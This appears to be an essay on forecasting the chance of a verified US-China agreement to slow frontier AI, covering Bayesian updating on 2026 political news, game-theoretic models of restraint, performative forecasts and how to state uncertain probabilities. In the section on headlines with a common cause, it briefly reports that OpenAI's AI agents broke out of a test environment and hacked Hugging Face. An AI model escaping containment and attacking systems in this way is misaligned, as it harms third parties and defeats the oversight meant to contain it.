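Suppose the forecaster starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees an event that is twice as likely if the world is heading for a deal as if it isn't. The odds become 2 to 9, which is 18 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises them to 4 to 9, or 31 percent.

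An event, however striking, should change the estimate only if its probability differs between futures with a deal and futures without one. If two presidents would praise cooperation at a summit in 90 percent of futures with a deal and 85 percent of futures without one, their praise raises a 10 percent estimate to about 10.5 percent. For any hopeful event, the forecaster should ask how probable it would be if no deal were coming. People easily skip this question because it is much easier to see how the event could lead to a deal.

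### Several headlines with one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether a deal is coming. Suppose an official tells two newspapers that the White House has begun drafting an offer to China. Either story alone would justify doubling the odds. But once the first appears, the second is almost certain to follow whether or not a deal is coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The estimate should stay at 18 percent after the second story, and doubling the odds again would wrongly raise it to 31 percent.

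The overlap is usually partial. Suppose that officials become alarmed about AI in 80 percent of futures with a deal and 40 percent of futures without one. Each sign of alarm, such as a worried speech, appears 90 percent of the time if they are alarmed and 10 percent of the time if they aren't. One sign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.42, or about 1.8. Someone who saw ten such signs and treated them as independent would raise the probability of a deal from 10 percent to 97 percent. The correct answer is 18 percent, because the signs are evidence only that officials are alarmed, and alarm is only twice as common in futures with a deal.

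Much of the political news of 2026 may have had a common cause of this kind. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, many people became far more alarmed as details emerged, and the hack shaped the debate about slowing down. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the September agreement to hold talks followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics.

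### The political events of 2026

Words are weak evidence because a government can say them without ever intending to sign anything. A commitment that sacrifices money, secrets or a competitive lead is stronger evidence, since fewer insincere parties will make it. Restraint that a rival has checked is the strongest evidence. Kokotajlo says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that, even without new technology, the United States and China could send people to each other's data centres to confirm by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. Idle chips earn nothing, so hardly anyone would agree to this just for show.

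None of the year's main political events came close to that. The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and the think tank IFP later put the number at more than 1,300. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown. Signing may have been awkward for some of them, but it didn't commit their employers or the government to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic then broadly endorsed the request. A letter like this would be fairly likely even if no deal were coming, because employees can be worried for years without changing policy.

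In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Admitting evaluators is a real concession, because outsiders will see things a company would rather hide, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. Company heads also have reasons to call for joint restraint even when they don't expect it. They can appear responsible while continuing to race, and blame governments for the lack of an agreement.

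Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident-reporting channel was less advanced. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Trump and Xi would discuss it at a summit on 18 and 19 November, and quoted an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end.

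A deal would probably need a dialogue, so a dialogue deserves more weight than a letter. But rivals who intend to keep racing could also use a hotline. If one country's AI agents got into the other's power grid, the first country's government would want to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the paper that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. That confidence would also make him less willing to give up the lead, which is why Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably the less likely of the two to want a deal.

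The White House accord of 29 September is harder to interpret. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement in which Trump and six technology companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It might be a first step towards binding rules or a way to avoid them. A government could want it for either reason, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. The Associated Press also reported Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI, a few days after he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". This is only moderate evidence against a deal, because presidents often reject a concession before making it, and another president will be in office for the last two years before a 2030 deadline.

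The table gives rough ratios for these events. It uses the definition of the scenario suggested earlier, that by the end of 2030 both governments have accepted inspections of each other's data centres and limits on training frontier models. The ratios are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Event in 2026 | Chance if a deal is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
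|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, with company support | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Amodei's essay, with support from rivals | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Voluntary White House accord | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Trump's refusal to slow down | 50% | 75% | 0.7 |

Multiplying all five ratios raises a 10 percent estimate to about 17 percent. But the letter, the essay and the dialogue all partly reflect the alarm that followed the hack. If their combined ratio is 1.8, instead of the 2.8 they would have as independent events, the estimate rises only to about 12 percent, so a forecast can reasonably change little after a year of dramatic news.

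### Kokotajlo's revision

Kokotajlo raised his own estimate for Plan A by a similar amount. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, the host Kevin Frazier said that after the Hugging Face hack Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered Plan D, the race, from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. His new estimate for Plan A is above the 3 to 15 percent in the *AI 2040* supplement but within the 5 to 20 percent that 80,000 Hours gives. The rise in Plan A implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, which is weaker evidence than in any of the doublings above.

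The fall in Plan D's probability is more informative. Of the 10 points it lost, at most 3 went to Plan A, and the rest must have gone to other plans, such as domestic regulation, sabotage of China's AI programme, or a complete halt. Kokotajlo thought the race twice as likely as Plan A before the revision, and almost equally likely afterwards. His revision implies that the news was 1.8 times as probable in a future with Plan A as in one with a race, but only slightly more probable with Plan A than with all the alternatives taken together. An event can therefore be strong evidence that the race will not simply continue, but weak evidence about whether a treaty will replace it.

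It is unclear how much of the change came from the hack itself. Kokotajlo called the employees' letter very encouraging and summarised it as "How about not plan D?" He had also told 80,000 Hours a few days earlier that government action on AI was going better than he had expected, while the AI systems were behaving worse. Anyone who adopts his 18 percent and then raises it because of the letter may be counting the letter twice.

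### Sudden reversals

Kokotajlo also argues that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years, once AI has changed things. If he is right, their doubts about a deal should count for less. He cites the Trump administration, which once treated licensing AI models as a terrible idea but later ordered a halt to the deployment of Anthropic's AI model Claude because people might bypass its safeguards. Axios' *First look*, published with *AI 2040* in July, described the administration as having only just come around to AI safety. Kokotajlo also points out that nobody was considering an American alliance with the Soviet Union until Germany invaded it in 1941.

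Political scientists have studied how such reversals happen. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and the political mood is favourable. He called this a policy window and observed that it seldom stays open for long. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that politicians and the public learn about at the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effect on policy depended partly on whether an organised group was already pressing for change.

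The German government's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 fits Kokotajlo's claim well. The government had extended the lives of its nuclear plants only months before. By the summer it had shut eight reactors, and parliament had voted to close the rest by 2022. Britain and France kept their plants after the same disaster. In the United States, the Sandy Hook school shooting failed to change national law. A gunman killed twenty children and six adults there in December 2012, and four months later the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers.

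The closest precedent for a US-China deal is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August. They had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so much of the work was ready. But they had never agreed on how many inspections to allow for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out. The crisis made a quick agreement possible, but only on the parts that didn't need inspectors. A frightening AI accident might similarly produce a quick ban on something visible and leave out the inspections that a verified slowdown requires.

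These cases show that insiders can be badly wrong about the future, but not how often, because people remember the reversals and nobody keeps a list of the policies that insiders correctly expected to stay the same. Tetlock's finding that political experts barely beat chance over several years is better support for Kokotajlo, though it applies to experts in general, Kokotajlo as much as his critics. It also doesn't imply that a deal is likely. If nobody can predict what will be feasible in 2029, an estimate of 60 percent is as suspect as one of 1 percent.

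Forecasters can treat expert scepticism like any other evidence. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and a writer at Semafor thought Plan A read a bit like a fairy tale. Suppose we would hear comments like these in 95 percent of futures without a deal and 80 percent of futures with one, the second figure being high because reversals surprise people. Hearing them would then lower a 10 percent estimate of the chance of a deal to about 8.5 percent.

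A forecaster can allow for policy windows by estimating the chance of a shock and what would follow it. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that an AI accident by 2030 will be frightening enough to open a window, a 20 percent chance of a deal if it does, and a 2 percent chance otherwise. The chance of a deal is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 9.2 percent. If such an accident happens, the estimate should rise to 20 percent. Raising it to 70 percent that week would ignore the past shocks that changed nothing. If months then pass without serious negotiations, the estimate should start to fall again, because the window is probably closing.

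Kingdon's account also gives a reason to prepare proposals before anyone wants them. The AI Futures Project wrote its ideas for domestic regulation in about a week after the employees' letter appeared, and admits they are less well thought through than Plan A.

### Choosing indicators in advance

A likelihood ratio is much easier to judge fairly before an event than after it, when enthusiasts and sceptics both have an interest in the answer. A forecaster can write down a few indicators, a date for each, and how far the estimate will move if the event happens by then or doesn't. The two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the present one. If a forecaster expects to raise the estimate whatever happens, the present estimate is too low.

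This rule limits how much anyone can learn from expected events. Suppose a scheduled round of US-China talks would take place in 95 percent of futures with a deal and 85 percent of the rest. Holding the talks raises a 10 percent estimate of a deal to 11 percent, while missing them lowers it to under 4. The November deadline for the next exchange was an event of this kind, so missing it would lower the estimate more than meeting it would raise it.

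The next table starts from 10 percent and gives invented chances for five indicators by the end of 2028. It leaves out the effect of the approaching deadline.

| Indicator | Chance if a deal is coming | Chance if not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments define an AI incident in writing | 70% | 45% | 15% | 6% |
| A US law limits the computing power that companies spend on improving models | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |
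| The two governments jointly test a device that checks what AI chips are doing | 40% | 4% | 53% | 6% |
| Each country lets the other count the chips in a large data centre | 25% | 1% | 74% | 8% |
| Either government ends the dialogue | 10% | 30% | 4% | 13% |

The law in the second row might resemble one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, which would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Kokotajlo thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted limits like these at home. But many American voters want regulation whatever China does, so such a law could also pass without any deal. It therefore gets a smaller ratio than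 the steps that involve both countries.

A joint test of a verification device is a natural next step for the existing dialogue. IFP recommends that the US government use the talks to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress. Smuggling makes it important to count chips. Kokotajlo worries that if the Chinese government doesn't know where all of China's chips are, it couldn't prove it was keeping a deal, even if both sides wanted one. He thinks the US should either enforce its chip export controls properly or repeal them.

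If several of these events happen, the forecaster can't simply multiply their ratios, because one can make another more likely. Two governments that have tested a device together are much more likely to let each other count chips, even if they never agree to slow down. The ratio for the chip count then has to compare futures in which the test has already happened, and might be 4 instead of 25. Each indicator also needs a clear definition. A device test might mean a working sensor in a real data centre or a demonstration at a conference, and only the working sensor would justify a large revision.

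### Letting the estimate fall

When a forecast has a deadline, each year without a deal is also evidence, because it removes some of the ways the forecast could still come true. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a deal by the end of 2030 a 10 percent chance, with the same chance each year if no deal has come before. That is 2.6 percent a year. The middle column of the table shows how the estimate falls if nothing else changes.

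| No deal by the end of | Same chance each year | Most of the chance in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| 2028 | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| 2029 | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The last column suits someone who agrees with *AI 2040* that the best opportunity will come when a new president takes office in 2029. It puts 1 of the 10 percentage points in 2027, 1 in 2028, 6 in 2029 and 2 in 2030. Passing 2027 and 2028 without a deal barely lowers the estimate, because those years hold only 2 of the 10 points, but passing 2029 without one removes most of the remaining chance. Writing down this spread at the start makes it harder to explain away a missed opportunity later.

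Some forecasters avoid lowering their estimate by moving the deadline. Someone who says "10 percent within four years" every December is forecasting a new event each time. That can be reasonable, but the earlier forecast, for the end of 2030, still has to fall. The later forecasts should usually fall gradually too, because each year without a deal makes a high yearly chance of one less plausible.

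Negotiations also take time. The second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles took almost three years. So if Washington and Beijing haven't started discussing limits by the middle of 2029, the estimate for 2030 should already be lower than the figure in the table, unless an emergency is forcing them to move faster.

AI progress can lower the estimate even if diplomacy doesn't change. Towards the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research moved from 2028 to 2030, and by August 2026 it was back to about 2028. If companies fully automate AI research before the two governments begin to negotiate, the governments can no longer make a careful agreement in advance, and most of the remaining chance is of a rushed deal after something has gone wrong.

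## Forecasts that affect whether cooperation happens

Governments decide whether to hold back partly by guessing what their rivals will do, and published forecasts can influence those guesses. The chance of an agreement therefore depends partly on what the parties expect. Forecasters usually treat an event as independent of their forecast, which is safe with the weather but not with an agreement of this kind.

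### Restraint that depends on trust

Game theorists study this problem with the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing to build more powerful AI, with these payoffs to the country choosing:

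| Its choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If q is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is above two thirds.

The two stable outcomes are that both countries restrain and get 4, which happens if each expects restraint, and that both race and get 2, which happens if each expects a race. A forecaster who knew exactly what both governments wanted would therefore still need to know what each expected of the other. If each leader sees a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back, both will race, even though both would prefer a deal. Raising one leader's estimate to 80 percent won't produce a deal if the other's stays at 60.

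In a prisoner's dilemma, each country races even if it is certain that the other won't. Suppose racing against a restrained rival pays 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q, so restraint is better only if q is above 2, which is impossible because q is a probability.

Verification can change this by changing the payoffs. Suppose both countries have signed a deal, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret programme early enough for the other side to start racing again, which gives both countries 2. A cheat can now expect 5 − 3d instead of 5, and the honest side gets 2d instead of 0. Restraint is the better choice when

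q > 2(1 − d) / (1 + d)

If inspectors catch half of all cheats in time, the threshold is two thirds, as in the stag hunt. If they catch 80 percent, it falls to 22 percent. If they catch a third or fewer, no level of trust is enough.

Plan A relies heavily on this. Astral Codex Ten describes the plan as a "trustless" agreement, one that should be worth keeping even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. That would help once the United States and China had signed, but an American president would first need some confidence that China would respond favorably to justify the political risk of making an offer.

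### Which game governments are playing

Analysts disagree about which game describes the AI race, mostly because they make different assumptions about what governments value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma in which states care more about being ahead of their rivals than about absolute safety. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone always ends up worse off. Someone who thinks leaders fear an AI catastrophe more than coming second would reject the assumption, and so has no reason to accept the conclusion.

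Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for both possibilities. In their model, two countries choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerated. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x of getting there first, which is below one half. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore brings an extra gain of

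g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, and a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above g/c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, g is 2. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 3, the threshold is again two thirds, but if it would mean a loss of 20, the threshold is only 10 percent.

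Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries is certain to succeed and that both see the same risks and rewards. They also examine a version in which the countries choose again each round until one succeeds. In that version, cooperation is easier to sustain if success is unlikely in any one round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. A government that expects artificial general intelligence within months has less reason to preserve a long-term relationship with its rival.

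*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler threshold. It assumes that the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone. If winning brings a benefit W and a catastrophe does harm D, then building while a rival has paused is a bad bet when the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 percent makes a mutual pause stable. A commenter objected that a leader might value winning much more in the hope that superintelligence would let them live almost forever.

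Even so, a pause can be stable without being the only stable outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be for a country to pause, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that a country does best to pause if its rival pauses, provided catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival keeps racing, pausing is best only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two values, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other. When one country is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing.

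Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, although real leaders face elections and can change their minds. They argue that leaders' perception of the danger matters more than the danger itself, and that public statements, surveys and AI safety summits since 2023 show concern rising. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

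A government also has to judge which game its rival thinks they are playing. Suppose Washington sees a stag hunt but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever happens. The chance that Beijing holds back is then at most 60 percent, so with the payoffs in the first example, Washington should race too. Privately convincing one government that AI is dangerous may therefore achieve little unless it knows the other is convinced too.

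It is also unclear how much a country would gain by cheating. AI Futures estimates that a secret Chinese project in its scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of overtaking the others, and so would not be worth attempting. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. If so, China might sign and cheat even if it expected its secret project to fail. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning. A deal that is easy to leave might still be stable if leaving gave a country little head start.

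Inspections also cost money, and they may have to become stricter over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers an example where each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a mutual race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. Cheating isn't worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheater in the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 after two years. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. Verified safety research on both sides extends this limit to about 25 months, while doubling the cost of monitoring rules out a deal from the start.

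The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, so Gan's result is a serious challenge to it, although the model's payoffs and costs are illustrative. The costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman considered the main obstacle to arms control. Even when a pause is worthwhile in Gan's model, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the governments still have to expect each other to cooperate.

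### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. A prophecy can also be self-defeating, since drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may avoid it and leave it clear.

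*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry that forecasts change what they predict back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that an accurate public forecast could still exist. Let f(p) be the true chance of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the true chance, at least one forecast is accurate, meaning f(p) = p. Suppose a treaty has a 5 percent chance if the published forecast is zero, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by half a point. Then f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, and a forecast of 10 percent is accurate.

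*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes an objection by Richard Henshel, who doubted that people's responses change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose governments act only on forecasts that put the chance of an AI disaster at 50 percent or more. If the true chance is 80 percent when they do nothing and 20 percent when they act, no published forecast can match it.

A stag hunt may have more than one accurate forecast. If a treaty has a 10 percent chance when everyone expects failure and an 80 percent chance when everyone expects success, a forecaster could be right by announcing either number. Calibration gives no reason to prefer one to the other. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions of this kind, but these are not always desirable. By announcing 10 percent, a perfectly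 calibrated forecaster might help keep two countries in a race.

Computer programs can make self-fulfilling forecasts unusually reliable. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes programs that cooperate once they prove that both will. Governments have no such proof of each other's intentions, so a forecast could reassure them only if they already trusted the forecaster.

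### Evidence from elections

The best evidence that published forecasts affect political behaviour comes from elections. Until the law changed, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the likely result in mainland France. Rebecca Morton and three colleagues estimated in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015) that knowing the exit poll results reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. The people who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found through experiments that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote.

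However, in *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber and three colleagues showed American voters polls that suggested either a close contest or a comfortable lead. The polls changed how close voters thought the contest was, but not whether they voted. Perhaps people stay home when the result seems almost certain, but smaller differences in closeness don't affect whether they vote.

These results don't carry over easily to governments. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter who learns the likely result loses little by staying at home. But a president's decision can determine whether there is a deal, and presidents have intelligence agencies and diplomats to tell them what a rival intends. Governments can also make promises to each other and check whether they are kept. An estimate from a small nonprofit is therefore unlikely to change Beijing's view of Washington much.

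A forecast could still influence governments indirectly. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a change in a prediction market's odds can lead donors, journalists, institutions and politicians to act in ways that make the predicted outcome more likely. Similarly, a foundation that sees a slowdown given a 5 percent chance might stop funding research on inspection technology, and the technology might then not be ready when a president wanted it. But the effect of any one forecast is very hard to measure, because these people also respond to polls, news stories and one another.

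### Forecasting one's own choice

It is unclear whether a president can use a forecast that covers, among other things, the president's own decision. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Spohn's argument, from the 1970s, concerns betting. Suppose a diner who hasn't chosen yet can buy a ticket that pays ten dollars if she orders fish. She can order the fish and collect the money, so the price she will pay for the ticket doesn't show how likely she thought she was to order fish.

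Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Someone who is sure she will choose rationally, and knows which option is best, must give every other option a probability of zero. But Levi argued that an option isn't open to her if she is certain she won't take it, so a theory meant to help her choose between several options would leave her with only one.

Critics including James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that self-prediction is possible and often sensible. The betting argument may show only that bets are a poor way to measure some beliefs. Offering a man money to exercise tomorrow also changes how likely he is to do it, yet he surely had some idea of the chance before the offer. A smoker who has broken five resolutions can weigh the reasons for stopping and still think she will probably fail. Joyce adds that a person's beliefs about what she is about to do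 are unusual because holding them can help make them true.

The critics seem right that such probabilities can exist, but Levi and Spohn identify a way to misuse them. A president who declines to make China an offer because "there is only a 10 percent chance that I will" has not given a reason against making one. She needs to consider what the offer would achieve, including how likely China is to accept.

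Outside observers, like the European government in the climate comparison, can still forecast the president's decision because they aren't making it. Most people who work on AI policy are somewhere between these observers and the president. An official in Washington may influence one memo but not the final choice, so she can forecast most of American policy while deciding what to write in her own memo.

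### What effort can change

The chance that a plan happens is also different from how much more likely someone's work makes it. The value of working for a deal is roughly

(chance with the work − chance without it) × (value of a deal − value of no deal)

One campaign might raise the probability of an outcome from 5 to 7 percent, while another might raise the probability of a different outcome from 60 to 60.5 percent. If the outcomes are equally valuable and the campaigns cost the same, the first campaign is worth four times as much, because it adds 2 percentage points rather than 0.5. On Lifland's estimates, the second factor is large for Plan A.

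Low probabilities are often hard to raise. A campaign that multiplies the odds of success by 1.2 raises a 60 percent probability to about 64 percent, but a 5 percent probability only to about 5.9 percent. An advocate of an unlikely deal therefore needs a reason to expect each hour or dollar to improve the odds more than it would for a likelier deal. One possible reason is that few people are working on it, so nobody has yet done some of the most useful work.

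Preparation might also matter a lot in the few futures where politicians become willing to act. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* calls this "playing to our outs", a poker term for relying on one of the few cards that could still win the hand. Suppose political will has a 10 percent chance of appearing, and having a detailed plan ready would then raise the chance of a deal from 30 to 60 percent. The overall chance of a deal would still be small, but the plan would double it from 3 to 6 percent. Alexander gives a similar reason for publishing Plan A, citing Milton Friedman's view that crises favour people who already have a plausible plan.

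This argument works only if the preparation is useful in that future. The same commenter thinks Plan A wouldn't be, because it does too little to restrict research into better algorithms. Anyone using the argument should also compare the preparation with other ways to spend the money, because three percentage points may be an excellent return on a small research grant but a poor one on half of a movement's budget.

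Work on a likely outcome can matter too, because its probability may already assume that people will keep working on it. If a treaty has a 60 percent chance only because hundreds of officials are negotiating it, that chance may drop to 20 percent if they all stop. An unlikely plan can be useful even if nobody adopts it. Alexander describes Plan A as a floor, meaning voters could ask any politician with a different AI policy whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good. Plan A can serve this purpose without being likely, as long as it is a good standard of comparison.

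*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kokotajlo's defense of recommending good policies even to an audience that probably won't listen. Giving advice takes little effort, but justifying a full-time campaign also requires an argument that it will make a difference.

### Reasons to shade an estimate

People who publish an estimate often want it to influence others. Someone who favours a deal may say 30 percent while believing 10, because supporters and donors prefer a cause that might succeed. An opponent may say 1 percent so that politicians dismiss the idea. A person who wants to warn the public about an AI race may also give a low number, to show that nobody has the problem under control.

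The AI Futures Project has reasons both to overstate and to understate its figure, since it recommends a deal and warns of what will happen without one, so its motives alone don't show whether 5 to 20 percent is too high or too low. All five forecasters think the race they want to prevent is more likely than the plan they recommend, which is some evidence of candour. But people who wanted to alarm their readers might give the same ranking.

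Scoring rules discourage shading less than they seem to. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but it may not if the announcement itself moves the event. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), one simple model makes the true probability drift towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old probability

Suppose the probability of a deal was 10 percent before the forecast, and α, the strength of the forecast's effect, is 0.3. A forecaster who announces 10 percent leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected score of 0.09. One who announces zero lowers the chance to 7 percent, which improves the expected score to 0.07. One who announces 40 percent raises the chance to 19 percent, but the forecast is still 21 points too high. For most treaty forecasts, α is probably close to zero, but it might be substantial if both governments trusted the forecaster.

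Shading also makes honest forecasts less useful. If advocates usually double their estimates, readers learn to halve them, and they will assume that an advocate who honestly says 10 percent believes 5. She then has a reason to say 20 just so that readers understand her correctly. Readers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to estimates that go against the forecaster's interests.

### Whether to publish discouraging odds

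The case against publishing a low estimate is strongest when the parties are barely confident enough in each other to cooperate. Suppose two leaders will each hold back only if they think the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If both put that chance at 70 percent, a respected forecast of failure could push them below the threshold. Publication might do more damage than private doubts because each leader would know the other had read the forecast too. A low estimate may also discourage researchers and officials whose work would have made an agreement easier.

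A government that overestimates the chance of a deal may neglect domestic safety rules or emergency plans. If the public later learns that forecasters exaggerated the odds to encourage cooperation, it will have less reason to believe their warnings. A low estimate can also make a deal more likely, by persuading people that it won't happen unless they work for it.

For Plan A, the case for publishing seems better. Washington and Beijing are probably nowhere near agreement, so an outside group's forecast would destroy little trust. Forecasters can avoid much of the remaining harm by publishing a separate estimate for each government, which the other needs more than the overall chance of a deal. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the United States makes a serious offer and a 60 percent chance that China would accept one, which gives a 12 percent chance of agreement. A Chinese official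 who saw only the 12 percent might think that forecasters doubted China, when they mainly doubted the United States. An American president who saw only that figure might decide that an offer was pointless, although it would probably succeed.

Publishing a forecast can do more harm when the forecaster is one of the parties. If an American negotiator announced that China had only a 5 percent chance of keeping its word, Beijing would reasonably take this as a sign that the United States was preparing to leave the deal. The negotiator should instead give the estimate to the president in private, while independent forecasters can continue to publish theirs.

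## How to state a low and uncertain probability

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance for Plan A, or something like it, could mean several things. Five people might each have given a number, with 5 percent the lowest and 20 percent the highest. One person might have worked out the chance under different assumptions, getting 5 percent from the most pessimistic and 20 percent from the most optimistic. Or one person might have studied the question at length and found no good reason to prefer any particular figure in that range.

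News should change these ranges in different ways. Suppose a forecaster gives a deal 20 percent if the next president is open to one and 5 percent otherwise. A reader who thinks there is a one in three chance of such a president can take a weighted average and get 10 percent. Once such a president is elected, the forecaster should drop the range and say 20 percent. But if the 5 and the 20 came from two people who disagree about China, both would probably raise their estimates after the election, and the gap between them might be as wide as before.

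A range also doesn't show where most of the estimates lie. For example, estimates that range from 5 to 20 percent average 8 percent if four people say 5 and one says 20, but 17 percent if four say 20 and one says 5.

A forecaster who gives a range has to explain what it describes, because readers may take it for a margin of error, like the one in an opinion poll. Pollsters could in principle find the true figure by asking every voter, but nobody can look up the true probability of a US-China deal. The 3 to 15 percent in the *AI 2040* supplement is clearly a spread of five people's estimates. The 5 to 20 percent is probably a spread as well, since Kokotajlo gives his own odds as a single number, but a few more words would have settled it. Carlsmith got his range for an AI catastrophe by varying his own assumptions.

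### Using a set of probabilities

An imprecise probability represents someone's degree of belief by a set of probability distributions instead of one. Each distribution in the set is a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities, and the person holds only the opinions that all of them share. If S is the set, the lower and upper probabilities of an event A are:

lower P(A) = the smallest p(A) for any p in S

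upper P(A) = the largest p(A) for any p in S

The lower probability that an event doesn't happen is 1 minus the upper probability that it does. So someone who puts the probability of a deal at 5 to 20 percent must put the probability of no deal at 80 to 95 percent. They firmly believe that a deal is less likely than not, but have no opinion on whether its probability is above 10 percent.

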